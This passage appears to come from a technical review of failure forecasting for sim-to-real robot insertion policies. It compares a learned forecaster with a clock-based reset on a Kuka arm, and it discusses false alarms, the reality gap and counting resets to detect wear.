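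One hardware study comes closer to testing whether a warning arrives in time. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to fit a wrench onto a nut with only 1 to 2 millimetres to spare. They also trained a failure forecaster on 10,000 simulated attempts. It uses recent positions of the wrench and nut to estimate the probability that the attempt will succeed within its time limit. On the real robot, a camera-based tracker supplies these positions. If the probability falls below a threshold, the arm lifts the wrench and tries again.

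Such a forecaster is well suited to failures in which little visibly happens. For example, friction can hold the wrench on top of the nut, and a stationary wrench may not produce a large prediction error. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* addresses the same problem for policies trained by imitation. Its monitor, Sentinel, checks separately for erratic actions and for lack of progress, and it detected over 97% of failures in the paper's tests.

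Liu and colleagues compared the forecaster with a simple clock, which resets an attempt when its chance of success, estimated from simulated attempts that had lasted as long, drops below 20%. The team made 50 attempts on a real Kuka arm with each of three nut sizes. The totals below combine the sizes, and the reset counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Failed attempts | Successful attempts with a reset |
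|---|---|---|
| No resets | 11 of 150 | none |
| Clock | 5 of 150 | 26 of 145 |
| Learned forecaster | 2 of 150 | 12 of 148 |

The drop from 11 failures to 2 is hard to attribute to chance, so the forecaster's warnings often came early enough to save the attempt. The difference between 5 and 2 failures is too small to show that the forecaster saved more attempts than the clock, but the forecaster interrupted fewer attempts that would have succeeded anyway. If about 11 attempts in each group would have failed without help, the clock saved about six and caused about 20 needless resets, while the forecaster saved about nine and caused about three.

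A needless reset wastes little time in this task, because lifting the wrench takes 15 time steps and a typical successful insertion takes about 30. With a limit of 128 steps, a warning by about step 83 leaves enough time for one more attempt. Liu and colleagues report how many resets occurred but not when, so their results don't give the lead time. They could measure it safely by letting some attempts continue after a warning, because a failed insertion does little damage if the controller limits the contact force. This would also give a proper false alarm rate, which is much harder to obtain on a robot that might fall.

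Liu and colleagues argue that a monitor for unusual measurements would warn too late here, because the wrench stays within a small area and its errors build up slowly. An attempt can be certain to fail well before any measurement looks abnormal. They didn't test such a monitor, but other results on hardware suggest it could also raise false alarms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) set alarm limits from successful runs of policies trained by imitation. In simulation, the limits still worked after the camera had moved. On real robots with unfamiliar starting conditions, most of the methods it tested performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run.

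Liu and colleagues' forecaster avoids some of this because it learned from both successes and failures, but it can have its own reality gap. Another version that predicted success within a short time window worked well in simulation but did not transfer directly to the real arm. It used the number of elapsed time steps as an input, and the real controller ran at a different frequency.

The forecaster also does not identify the mismatch behind a failure. In simulation, Liu and colleagues raised the friction coefficient between wrench and nut from 0 to 1. For the nut size used in training, success fell from 93% to 88% without resets and from 98% to 94% when the forecaster triggered resets. The resets made up for some of the extra friction, but an operator could not have learned from any single reset that friction had changed.

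When an arm repeats the same task all day, the number of resets across many attempts might warn of a failure that a single attempt would not reveal. If 8% of successful attempts normally include a reset, eight or more of 30 successful attempts would include one by chance only about once in 500 batches. Counting resets could therefore reveal a worn wrench or a damaged nut while every attempt is still succeeding.
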